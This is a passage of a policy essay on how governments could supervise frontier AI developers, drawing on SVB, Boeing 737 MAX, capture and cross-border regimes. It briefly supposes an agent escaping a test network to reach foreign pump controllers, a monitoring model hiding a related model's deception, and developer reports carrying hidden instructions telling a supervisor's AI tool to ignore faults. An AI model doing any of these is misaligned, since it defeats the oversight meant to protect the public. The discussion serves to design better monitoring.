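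The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB together with the state. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's own review, gives most of the dates.

| When | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | The bank was growing fast and managed its risks poorly | Rated its management satisfactory every year |
| November 2021 | Its plans for coping with large withdrawals had six faults | Sent six findings but put off lowering its ratings |
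| May 2022 | Its board, risk managers and internal auditors were all ineffective | Demanded immediate action on all three |
| July–August 2022 | Its own stress test showed that it could run short of cash | Called the 30-day shortage "operational", lowered its management rating and planned an informal enforcement agreement |
| October–November 2022 | It had changed the stress test's assumptions, and its interest-rate model was unreliable | Left the new assumptions for a 2023 review, issued one finding on the model and planned another downgrade |
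| February 2023 | Its unrealised losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital by the previous autumn | Used it as an example in a presentation to the Federal Reserve's Board |

In the early years, supervisors had too little time and expertise to see how serious the problems were. SVB had about three dedicated examiners while its assets grew from $50 billion to more than $100 billion. They spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020. A computer model for dividing their time recommended only 50 hours a year for liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. Officials told the inspector general that the model was meant for banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

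By late 2021 the main problem was that supervisors hesitated to act. SVB had passed $100 billion in assets, so a larger and more experienced team took over its supervision. That team quickly found the six faults and considered lowering a rating. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials decided they needed more evidence. The downgrade took another nine months. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach too deliberative and too dependent on consensus. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

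Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, gave a different explanation in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He said that supervisors had concentrated on processes and immaterial risks. The 31 findings still open when SVB failed partly support this. Thirteen concerned computer systems and data, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, the two weaknesses behind the run. But six of those seven had been open for 16 months, so poor priorities do not explain why nobody forced the bank to act on them.

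AI supervisors could learn from this to set a deadline for each serious finding. By that date, the supervisor would have to close the finding, restrict the company or explain in writing why she has done neither. A nine-month delay would be worse in AI because, at the rate METR measured, models' time horizons would grow almost sixfold in that time.

SVB also made its risks look smaller by changing how it measured them. Without raising more cash, it adopted new assumptions in October 2022 that lowered the cash requirement in its 30-day stress test by about $13 billion. A developer whose agent failed a safety test could similarly improve the result by giving the agent less time or counting fewer results as failures. The supervisor should require results under both the old and new methods, and rely on the old one until she has approved the change.

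The comparison with AI has limits. Analysts outside SVB knew about its bond losses because banks publish their holdings and bonds have market prices. There is no comparable measure of the danger from an AI model, so an AI supervisor would often have a better excuse for hesitating. But bank supervisors have to worry that a public warning will start a run. A warning about an AI model might help attackers, but it would not usually cause the failure it describes. Governments also know how to close a bank and protect its customers, while nobody has a reliable way to recover stolen model weights.

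### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. These authorised representatives work for the company but are supposed to act for the FAA when they check an aircraft. Regulators delegate because the manufacturer has far more engineers and knows the aircraft best. AI developers have the same advantages over regulators.

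Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* explains that MCAS used data from only one sensor, so a single fault could make the software push the nose down even when the aircraft wasn't pointing too high.

The hazard stayed hidden despite early signs of it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software, MCAS, activated unexpectedly. Business Jet Traveler reports that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but did not tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn about it, and those officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That year an authorised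 representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, but these did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Good Morning America reports that an FAA analysis then projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, or about one every three years, if nobody changed MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and less than five months after the first crash a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

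The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the 737 MAX crashes to faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) adds that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Concealment therefore explains only part of the failure, because the regulator sometimes had the right advice and ignored it.

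The most important lesson for AI is that an approval should cover only the version and permissions that the supervisor reviewed. Suppose a developer's safety team clears an agent that can read a water company's pump settings, and a product team later lets it change them. The first assessment would then be as out of date as the one for the weaker MCAS. Anyone who carries out checks on the supervisor's behalf should also have a legal duty to report serious concerns directly to the supervisor, even if a manager at the company disagrees.

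A supervisor should also repeat some of the delegated work herself. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new aircraft again, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors do the work in the other weeks, so the agency can compare Boeing's work with its own. A supervisor of an AI developer could rerun a random tenth of the developer's tests and look for a pattern in the differences.

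Disclosure would help less with AI than it would have at Boeing, whose engineers had designed MCAS and could describe exactly what it did. An AI developer may report everything it knows and still miss a dangerous behaviour, because nobody designed that behaviour. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX within days because airlines cannot hide their planes, but they could not shut down every copy of an open-weight model in the same way.

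### Why supervisors go easy on companies

Capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, an official goes easy on a company because she hopes for something from it, usually a well-paid job. In cultural capture, she sees its staff every day, admires them and gradually adopts their view of what is reasonable. AI supervisors would be exposed to both, because developers pay very well and many people qualified to supervise them already have friends at those companies.

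Discretion makes capture harder to prove, since an official can describe almost any lenient decision as a judgement. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking that judgement against the evidence. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo points out that a bank knows when an official has demanded too much and can complain to her superiors or to Congress. The public, however, usually cannot tell that she has demanded too little until something fails, perhaps years later.

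Tarullo doubts that the hope of a job explains much of this leniency. A bank that hires a former supervisor probably wants someone rigorous, and he cites Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their knowledge of the rules. He thinks career incentives inside the agency matter more. Leaders send supervisors a list of priorities, and a supervisor who works through it is safe even if the bank later fails. If she spends a month on an unlisted worry that comes to nothing, her superiors may think less of her. Several supervisors told Tarullo that a future failure seemed unlikely, while the consequences of ignoring their superiors' priorities were immediate.

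Supervisors also face political pressure to hold back in good times. When US regulators proposed guidance on risky property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. A supervisor who delayed a popular AI model could expect similar complaints from the model's customers, and might never be able to prove that the delay had prevented any harm.

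The right remedy depends on why supervision fails. A ban on taking industry jobs will not help an official who stays silent because she fears her own boss. She needs a way to record a concern without her boss's approval, and an agency that sets aside time for problems not on the list.

### Do the remedies work?

Wills lists remedies for capture, including rotation, waiting periods before supervisors can join the companies they oversaw, reviews across companies, overlapping supervisors and peer review. The SVB case offers some evidence on all of them except waiting periods.

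Rotation can work. The new team at SVB found serious faults in an area the old team had consistently praised, though the new team also had more specialists and a more thorough programme. The change also caused delay, because newcomers had to learn the bank and were reluctant to contradict their predecessors. If AI supervisors need a year to understand a developer and move on after five, a fifth of every team is always learning, and with three-year terms a third would be. Teams should therefore change a few people at a time, and newcomers should give their first rating without having to justify changing the old one.

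Waiting periods have weaker support. US law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. If Tarullo is right about why banks hire supervisors, a longer ban would prevent little favouritism. It could also deter AI engineers from becoming supervisors, because their knowledge might be out of date after two years away. Making supervisors wait six to twelve months, with pay, before joining a company they supervised would be a reasonable compromise. It would at least stop them from negotiating a job with a company while deciding whether to delay its model.

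Officials can spot an unusual company by reviewing several companies together. Silicon Valley Bank first took part in the Federal Reserve's yearly comparison of large banks' liquidity in 2023. The reviewers' preliminary view was that its stress test was inadequate and that the bank had to act immediately, but the bank failed before they finished. Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, a supervisor could ask them all the same question within a month, such as how many of their agents' actions happen without human approval. She would have to avoid revealing one company's methods in her questions to another.

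Overlapping supervisors can help or hinder. In 2014 the economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi published a comparison of federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same US banks. The federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often, so a second opinion can correct a lenient one. But SVB also had a federal and a state supervisor, and when it failed, their agreement with the bank was about to go back to the California supervisor for another review. Overlap works best when either supervisor can act alone, because if both have to approve every step, they can move only as fast as the slower one.

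Peer review failed badly in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Staff at the Federal Reserve's Board rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 they also praised the handover to the new supervisory team. The same Board staff took part in decisions about large banks' ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own work. Reviewers should come from outside that decision-making chain, and they should examine a random sample of files each year instead of waiting for a failure.

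### When supervisors do too much

A supervisor can also be too strict, even while being too lenient: strict about small things and lenient about large ones. Tarullo thinks priority lists encourage this, because supervisors issue findings on minor matters to show that they have covered each item. They may also insist that every bank copy one "best practice" when another method works as well. An AI supervisor could easily make this mistake by requiring every developer to monitor its agents the way the first company she visited did. She should state the result she wants, such as detecting a break-in within an hour, and let the company choose the method.

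Political misuse is more dangerous. A government could cite secret evidence to delay the models of a company that had criticised it. It could also help a favoured company without changing any law. Tarullo describes how agency leaders can quietly relax the rules by telling staff to look less closely or by demanding more proof before staff act. Written reasons and a right of appeal protect a company from unfair treatment, but nobody appeals against leniency. The supervisor should therefore publish yearly figures for each company, including the number of serious findings, their average age and how often senior officials overruled staff. These figures would reveal few technical secrets and would make a sudden change after an election easy to see.

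A supervisor's responsibilities also tend to grow. An office that has access to every frontier model will attract requests to check them for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and political slant. These problems are real, but each new task takes time from the original ones, and several would give politicians a reason to influence what models say. Wills warns against this. Legislators can limit the growth by listing the harms the supervisor may act on.

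Large companies can benefit from heavy supervision. If responding to a supervisor costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 4 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The larger company might lobby for more requirements to keep rivals out. The size of the team and the number of reports should therefore depend on how dangerous a company's models are, so that a small developer with one moderately capable model does not need as large a compliance department as its biggest competitors.

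Finally, thieves may find it easier to steal companies' information from the supervisor than from the companies themselves. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that hackers had broken into its email system. They had been able to read about 100 officials' messages for more than a year, and the messages included sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by sharing less information with the agency electronically, so the breach also made supervision harder.

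An AI supervisor's files on unreleased models would greatly interest spies. She can reduce the risk of theft by examining weights and security records on the developer's own machines and keeping only her conclusions. But the developer could then see which files she opened and guess what she suspected. Its machines should therefore encrypt the record of her searches with a key that only her agency holds.

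### How many people would it take?

A team of 15 to 20 people for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 90 to 120 people in total. The New York Fed also had about nine risk specialists for each of its largest firms, and the same ratio here would add about 54. With one manager for every ten staff, the total comes to roughly 160 to 190. Nvidia mainly sells chips and might need a smaller team, while a company whose models do much of its research might need a larger one.

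The supervision of SVB suggests that these team sizes are realistic. After the bank moved to the stricter programme, the San Francisco Fed asked for a team of 20 and had filled 15 of the posts by December 2022. Supervisors spent 24,719 hours on SVB that year, more than three times as many as in 2019.

Existing AI bodies would struggle to supply so many people:

- **EU AI Office:** It had about 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on policy, research funding and other parts of the AI Act.
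- **UK AI Security Institute:** It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year. It is probably the best equipped of the three for testing.
- **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation:** Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024. If each expert cost $350,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for fewer than 30.

At the same rate, 175 people would cost about $61 million a year, or $10 million for each of the six companies, not counting computing power for tests. That is little for companies that spend billions on AI. Hiring enough people would be harder than funding them, since the developers want the same experts.

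Fees usually pay for supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers almost all its costs from the companies it regulates, partly by charging for inspectors' hours. Hourly charges give a company a reason to answer questions quickly, but they also let it complain about the price of every extra question. A yearly charge based on the company's spending on AI development would avoid those complaints and cost smaller developers less.

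But fees do not guarantee enough staff. The Federal Reserve funds itself, yet its supervision staff fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. An AI law could set a minimum size for the team supervising each company and require the supervisor to report every year how many posts were empty.

### Can AI do some of the supervising?

Supervisors already use software to check more material than their staff could. FINRA's algorithms search US securities trades for signs of manipulation. The European Central Bank has tools that search supervisory documents and read the questionnaires banks submit about new directors. METR, which evaluates AI models, went further and had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning.

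Tarullo considers AI the most promising long-term remedy for the weaknesses of bank supervision, though he admits this is speculative. He imagines a model that reads banks' financial data, their messages to supervisors and confidential examination reports, and flags unusual patterns. Supervisors would investigate each warning and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. The model would have no career to protect, so it could flag an unpopular concern that a person might keep quiet about.

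The record of supervisors' decisions may matter more than the model they use. According to Tarullo, a model that Federal Reserve staff in Washington used had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed up. The tool that recommended 50 hours for liquidity relied on a model for much smaller banks, and some examiners believed they had to accept its recommendations. One called the suggested hours "a detrimental handcuff". A supervisor should test an AI tool on the kind of company she oversees, and her staff should be free to overrule it.

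False alarms could also use up the time the tool was supposed to save. Suppose a developer's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the tool wrongly flags one in 1,000. If each of the 1,000 alarms takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 167 hours, enough to occupy more than 20 people for a full day, and the supervisor's whole team would do nothing else. She would have to group similar alarms and check a sample of each group, which would let some real problems through.

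#### Using the companies' own models

The best models for this work come from the companies under review. If a supervisor used OpenAI's model on OpenAI's servers to examine OpenAI, the company might learn what she was investigating. It could also update the model partway through the examination, or withdraw it during a dispute. Running a fixed copy on government computers would solve these problems, but the developer would have to trust the government with the model's weights.

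The model's judgement might still be biased. In a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, language models that graded summaries tended to prefer their own, even when people considered others equally good. A model might similarly overlook a flaw in a closely related model because both learned from the same data. A model that had learned to deceive its developer might hide the evidence. A developer's report could also contain hidden instructions for the supervisor's tool to ignore a fault.

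She could use a rival's model instead, but the rival might gain from a harsh verdict, and models from different companies can share blind spots. An open-weight model run by her own staff would be more independent. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's comparison of benchmark scores. Such a model is good enough to sort documents and find missing records, but may not be good enough to catch deception by a more capable model.

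The supervisor can test whether a model misses more faults in its maker's logs than in other companies' by planting faults in both. Her staff could hide 200 known faults in copies of several developers' logs and give the copies to several models, including those developers' own. If one model found 95 per cent of the faults in other companies' logs but only 70 per cent of those in its maker's, she would know not to use it to check its maker. Staff would have to write new faults for every round, because a developer that obtained the old ones could train its model to find them. They should also read some of the logs in which no model found a fault, since planted faults include only the kinds that people have already thought of.

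## What if the developer or the model is abroad?

A supervisor with a full team and good tools still has authority only in her own country. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their supervisors will deal mainly with foreign companies. Even the United States, home of most leading developers, has to deal with open-weight models from China.

Suppose a foreign company built the water-utility agent. The company might sell it to utilities in the supervisor's country, keep it for staff and customers elsewhere, or publish its weights for anyone to download. The supervisor would have quite different powers in each case.

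### A foreign company that sells at home

She has the most power over a foreign company when it wants customers in her country. The law can give a foreign seller the same duties as a domestic one and bar it from the market if it refuses to meet them. The EU already supervises American developers this way. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports that companies must prove they comply to operate in the EU, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of those powers.

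A small country has less leverage. A developer that earns $100 million of its $20 billion annual revenue there might give up that 0.5 per cent rather than open its logs. Small countries could negotiate together or rely on a larger supervisor's findings.

A government outside the United States cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco without permission. Bank regulators handle this problem by having the supervisor in a bank's home country lead, while supervisors in other countries receive its findings and check the local business. AI supervisors could divide the work similarly, but only if the developer's home country has a supervisor with findings to share.

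The home government can also cut off a model without asking anyone abroad, as the United States did with Fable in June. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers in other countries. A supervisor should therefore make sure hospitals and utilities that depend on a foreign model have a replacement ready.

### A foreign company that does not

Now suppose the developer uses the agent only in its own offices abroad, and the agent escapes from a test network and reaches pump controllers in the supervisor's country. The company does no business in that country, so the supervisor can't fine a local branch or threaten its access to customers there. The supervisor might first hear of the agent from a water company.

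She would have to act on what is inside her borders. She could get utilities to repair their controllers and ask domestic cloud companies to cut off machines that the agent was using. If her country makes advanced chips or the equipment to produce them, her government could block their sale to the developer.

An early warning from the developer's own government would help more than any of this. Britain and Norway took a small step towards this on 12 November 2026, when ministers agreed to explore sharing knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no rights or obligations, so neither country has to warn the other.

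### An open-weight model with no point of sale

If the company publishes the weights, the supervisor has even less control than she would over a domestic open-weight model, because she cannot delay publication.

Her one advantage is that she can download the model too. She can remove its safeguards and test it without anyone's permission, and the developer cannot change her copy. A team with its tests ready could find out within days whether the model can break into the controllers, and could then warn the utilities.

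### How long would a national restriction hold?

Open-weight models also limit what she can achieve by restricting closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also differs by skill. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

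Suppose the supervisor blocks a closed model on 1 January, the day it was due to go on sale. If the gaps hold, anyone could download a model with similar general abilities by about April, and one with similar hacking skills by July or early August. A 60-day delay would still be worthwhile if utilities used it to repair their controllers. A permanent ban would give them about six months, after which the ban would mainly affect customers who obey the law.

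She should therefore treat a national restriction as a way to gain time, and decide in advance how to use it. She would also need to measure the gap for the skill that worries her, because Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmark scores and could be badly wrong for a skill like designing a virus. The gap could also change, for example if foreign developers could no longer train on the blocked model's answers.

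### Three ways to supervise across borders

A restriction would last longer if other countries adopted it. Governments would then need a way to tell whether everyone was keeping to it.

#### Common standards that peers check

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. The standards have no legal force until members write them into their own laws, and experts from other countries then grade the result. In 2014 they graded the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted banks from holding capital against a certain risk in some derivatives trades. The EU kept that exemption, so a bad grade can embarrass a government without getting it to change its rules.

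AI reviewers could check whether a country's supervisor has enough staff and a legal right to see models. Two countries' institutes could also run the same test on the same model and compare results. A network of such institutes already exists. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) want the network to help make results comparable, and they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

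This would work reasonably well for models sold in several countries. It would not cover countries that stayed out or models that a developer hid from its own supervisor. Reviewers might also be too lenient, as the Federal Reserve's reviewers were when they assessed the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

#### Inspection of declared sites

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a loss they have to detect. But before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because they checked only what Iraq had declared. A 1997 protocol gives them wider access in countries that accept it.

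In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regimes and, later, try out inspections of data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with reports of how companies used them. They could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn only whether the chip was in use, which would protect the company's secrets.

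Large training sites would be hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. But a company could spread training across many smaller sites or find a method that needs less computing, and Belfield accepts that either would weaken the case for the plan.

The weights would be even harder to track, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, whereas stealing plutonium shrinks the stock. The agency also couldn't tell by counting chips whether a declared training run had produced a dangerous model, so it would need the right to test models as well.

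#### Chips or customers in return for oversight

Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and auditors would randomly check that it was where its owner claimed.

Exporters would have a strong position because many of the steps in making these chips can each be done by only one to three companies. By contrast, Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list. But the agreement would not reach chips that a country already owned, smuggled in or made itself. It could also encourage China to make more of its own chips.

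Governments can instead offer foreign developers access to customers in exchange for inspection. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if, for three years in a row, US inspectors could not examine their auditors. China had long refused such inspections, but in 2022 it allowed them for audit firms from mainland China and Hong Kong. A similar condition might persuade a Chinese AI developer that wanted American customers to accept inspection, although Beijing would probably guard a frontier model more closely than a company's accounts. It would not affect a developer that did not want those customers or that gave its weights away.

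Shared tests are the best place to start because they require the least trust. They would not be enough for foreign open-weight models, since governments would have to know about a dangerous model before its developer published it. Only inspections or controls on chips could give them that early warning, and both would take years to set up.

### What have governments promised so far?

Governments said a great deal about AI in the autumn of 2026 but accepted few duties. In September, leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for three things:

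- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify them and call countries together when models cross capability thresholds.

None of this requires signatories to pass a law, so the testing will be mandatory only where a legislature requires it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the supporters on 22 September. The United States and China, which have the most power over frontier developers, were not among them.

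The Paris Declaration of 9 November contains firmer promises. Nine developers and other AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it alongside nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan. Frontier developers promised ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. On open-weight models, the developers only acknowledged the risk that people remove safeguards. The declaration has no deadlines, inspectors or penalties, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

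Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve the public good. So far only Britain has made commitments. Its AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

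The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico story, points out that these two would also be the hardest to satisfy. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes Britain's choice to put an international agreement before a domestic AI law. That choice has made Britain's task harder, because it will be asking others to accept independent checks that its own law does not require.

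#### The talks between Trump and Xi

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Axios reported that the channel would deal with AI incidents, alongside a regular dialogue between the two countries. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese waterworks, officials would at least know whom to call. The channel's usefulness will depend on what each government chooses to report.

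Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

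These statements commit neither country to inspections, tests or limits on its developers. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two presidents remained far apart on the day they met. Xi's position is hard to test because China has not offered to let foreign inspectors check it.

### Does national supervision only help rivals?

Opponents of national supervision argue that it burdens a country's own developers while foreign ones continue as before, and that the same dangerous abilities would appear a few months later in models the country could not supervise.

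Many people who want tighter control accept part of this argument. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reason that no single company or country can slow AI down alone. They still urged the United States to act, by supporting an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

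The argument is strong against a long ban or a tight cap on research in one country, given how close the best open-weight models are. It is much weaker against inspections, tests and incident reports, which take some of a developer's time but let its research continue. Supervising developers' security could even hold rivals back, since a foreign developer gains far more from stealing a model's weights than from a few weeks' delay to its release.

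National supervision also protects domestic developers in their home market. If the water-utility agent has to pass a test before a utility can buy it, foreign sellers' agents have to pass too, so the test doesn't put domestic developers at a disadvantage at home. They might still lose customers abroad, where a rival could sell an untested agent sooner.

A country that supervises its own developers also learns how to verify an agreement with others. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, partly because American officials doubted they could check the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site to compare their methods. Similarly, American inspectors could practise counting chips and auditing training runs in American data centres,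 and hire people to try to deceive them. They would then know which methods worked before the United States had to rely on those methods in China.
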